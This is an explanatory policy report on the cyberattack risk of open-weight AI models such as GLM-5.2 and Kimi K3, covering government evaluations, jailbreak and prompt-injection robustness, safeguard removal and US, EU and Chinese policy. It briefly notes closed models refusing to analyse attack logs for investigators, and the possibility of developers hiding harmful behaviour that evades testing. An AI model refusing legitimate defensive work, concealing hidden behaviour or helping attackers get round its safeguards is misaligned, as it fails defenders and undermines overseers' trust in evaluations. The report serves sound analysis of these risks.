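The US testing agency CAISI tested the second premise on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). It never refused in ten other tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

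These results show only how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well they resist jailbreaks. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

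A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 is to jailbreak, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This seems inconsistent with CAISI's finding that the model was moderately robust to public jailbreaks, but hackers may have found better jailbreaks than the public ones, and forum users have reasons to boast.

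Removable safeguards also have a legitimate use. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its July break-in because closed models refused to analyse the attack logs. Their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

### How soon open models become dangerous

AISI and Epoch AI estimate that open models were roughly four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in 2026. AISI argues that this lag gives organisations with access to the best closed models time to defend themselves before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

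The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows roughly what an open model could do by the summer. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 initial access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and asked it to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

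The American models had an advantage in this comparison because the testers had switched off their filters for ordinary customers. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal, the gap between K3 and a closed model is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the scores.

Epoch AI found a more practical danger in October. Software projects such as the Firefox browser often publish a security fix in their source code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, which an ordinary criminal could afford. The attacks would stop working on any computer that installed the update, so the result also supports shipping fixes faster.

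The House chairmen go further, concluding that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lag in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's September report that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, a model "deemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier". Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so whether their conclusion holds depends on the test. Either lag is too short for a hospital that takes a year to replace old software.

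### What attackers have done

The clearest official account of misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers took software written for authorised security testing and ran it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such package was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission.

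Resellers give criminals unauthorised access to other companies' services, which may include closed models. The NCSC's account did not separate the two sources, so it's uncertain how much of the rise would have happened without open models.

Reports of individual attacks also leave it unclear whether the attackers relied on open weights. According to public reports cited by the House chairmen, an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the early autumn used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the attacker may have used that service without needing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government by "open-source AI agents", a phrase that can describe the software around a model rather than the model itself.

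The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would lack without them. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two accounts are compatible if attackers were mainly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster.

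### Added risk

Opponents of limits argue that a model's ability to help an attacker is the wrong thing to measure. What matters is how much harm its release adds:

added risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

The second term is well above zero, because attackers could still use older open models, stolen access to closed ones, or ordinary hacking tools. The NCSC's finding of no new capability is good evidence for this.

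But it does not reduce the added risk to zero, because lower costs also matter. Suppose a criminal has $10,000 and each attempted attack has a 2% chance of success. At $1,000 per attempt, the criminal can afford ten attempts and has an 18% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If a cheap model cuts the cost to $100, the criminal can afford a hundred attempts, which raises that chance to 87% even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

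The result also depends on the baseline. Moonshot AI tested how well several models could exploit real software flaws. K3, which it published in July, solved 33.3% of the tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, and an unreleased version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. Releasing that version after V4.1-Flash was public would have raised the best open score by less than five percentage points, but the increase over K3 would have been 57 points. A regulator who compared each model only with the previous one could approve every release and still allow a large total increase in risk.

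The added-risk argument also depends on where models are developed. The strongest open models are Chinese, so an American limit on publishing weights would leave attackers with most of what they have now and deprive American companies and researchers of domestic open models.

Defenders gain from open models too. The NCSC expected capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack. By Z.ai's own count, GLM models have uncovered over 2,400 security flaws, and it rates more than 1,000 of those as critical or high in severity. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work.

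But the gains are uneven. According to NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, defenders can't use AI the same way attackers do. A company that finds a flaw has to write a fix, test it and persuade everyone to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Open models probably help large software companies with good security teams more than they hurt them, but a small firm with neglected systems may well be worse off.

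### What open developers can do before release

Developers have some options between full release and no release. Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on the company's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

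The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model kept five-sixths of the improvement over K3:

(81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 0.83

Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at reading and writing programs, which customers want. Filtering can't remove that skill without making the model worse at ordinary work. The scores also come from Moonshot AI's own test.

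Moonshot AI did achieve its narrower aim, at least by its own figures. K3.1 Pro scored 81%, behind V4.1-Flash, whereas a score of 90.5% would have put it ahead. Filtering should also be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because restoring the missing knowledge requires assembling suitable data and training the model on it.

Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During a delay, the developer can still correct mistakes, and defenders can use the model to find flaws before attackers do. But a delay of a few weeks is short compared with the time many organisations take to update their systems.

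Competition may work against such restraint. In August, Axios reported that Chinese labs were tuning their open models to be better at cyber tasks while some American labs were slowing releases over security risks. Z.ai promoted a model by publishing its hacking scores, even though it delayed releasing that model's weights. A developer that filters or waits bears the commercial cost alone, and a rival's release can cancel much of the benefit.

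### Concerns about openness and concerns about China

American debates often combine two sets of concerns. The table separates them by comparing an American open-weight model trained from scratch, a Chinese open-weight model run on American computers, and a closed service that a Chinese company runs in China.

| Concern | American open model | Chinese open model, run in the US | Chinese closed service |
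|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can remove the safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer cannot withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Users' data go to China | No | No | Yes |
| Training may include Chinese censorship | No | Yes | Yes |
| The developer may have hidden harmful behaviour for Beijing | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Customers rely on a Chinese company for new versions | No | Yes | Yes |

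According to CyberScoop, a House committee report on DeepSeek claimed that the company's app sends detailed user data to China. That is a good reason to avoid the app, but it does not apply to a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers.

Censorship can remain in a model's weights. In its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but little in English. An American company that uses the model to write code in English may never notice, but the censorship would be a serious problem for a newspaper that uses it to summarise Chinese politics.

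Hidden behaviour is the hardest of these concerns to assess, because a model can pass every test its examiners think of. The House chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such behaviour. Public weights help somewhat. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not observe the tests or change the model during them.

CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 when Just Security published an article arguing for restrictions. The article describes the models' safeguards as consistently weak and says that one DeepSeek model never refused CAISI's requests for help with cyberattacks or internet fraud. GLM-5.2 did better. No publicly available attack could trick it into following instructions hidden in an email or document, which is known as hijacking, and it withstood more of CAISI's custom attacks than the other open models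 did. The American closed models did better still. Since Chinese models differ this much, a rule based only on country of origin is a crude way to keep out insecure ones.

### Policies on open release, 2024 and 2025

The US government first considered limits on open weights in detail in 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, opened a public consultation in February 2024 and published its conclusions that July. It applied the added-risk test, which it called "marginal risk", and found too little evidence to justify restricting the models then available. It recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act if the evidence changed. All the models in the hacking tests above came later.

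President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but encouraged open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and because American ones could become a worldwide standard. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

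The EU AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents.

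DeepSeek V3's final training run used about a third of the threshold compute, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 42 billion active parameters, such as Muse Spark Open, would cross the threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens. V4.1-Flash has at most 16 billion active parameters and would need over 100 trillion. It may therefore fall below the threshold despite its high score on Moonshot AI's hacking test. Training compute is easy to write into a law but a poor guide to how much a model helps attackers. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

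China's government has supported open release more directly. According to the House chairmen, its State Council ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and leading developers receive subsidised computing and money from state funds. The chairmen call this a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and quote researchers at a state academy who describe it in similar terms.

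Beijing also has a domestic reason for the policy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote that the open ecosystem lets China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", as quoted in The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Beijing's support may not last, because the government is reportedly interested in restricting foreign access.

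### The American debate over Chinese models in 2026

House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar opened their investigation in April 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), it covered Chinese models available through APIs as well as those with open weights, so its main concern was the models' origin. In July the chairmen wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese AI. They acknowledged in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies may choose these models for their capability, lower cost and ease of customisation.

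Several US agencies had restricted particular Chinese AI platforms by then, but CDO Magazine noted that private companies could legally use them. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Just Security article called for harsher measures, including "direct action to degrade China's AI developers".

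The chairmen published their report on 20 November after examining documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the twelve recommendations. The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These measures are much narrower than a ban on private use.

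The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison illustrates how customers can come to depend on a low-priced supplier. It is weaker on how hard it is to switch, because replacing a model requires no physical work on mobile-phone masts. The chairmen themselves estimate that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing the Huawei equipment took years. They are right that models are harder to trace, since anyone can adapt and rename one, and a bill of materials would help with that.

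None of these restrictions would do much to prevent misuse. Barring GLM-5.3 from federal contracts would not stop a criminal from using it to attack a bank, and the weights would remain available abroad. The restrictions would mainly reduce dependence on Chinese developers and the risk that one of them has hidden something in a model.

The chairmen's first group of recommendations is about building American alternatives. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A strong American open model would give those companies another option, but it would also give attackers another model to download. Its developer would have to decide, as Moonshot AI did, how much hacking ability to leave in.
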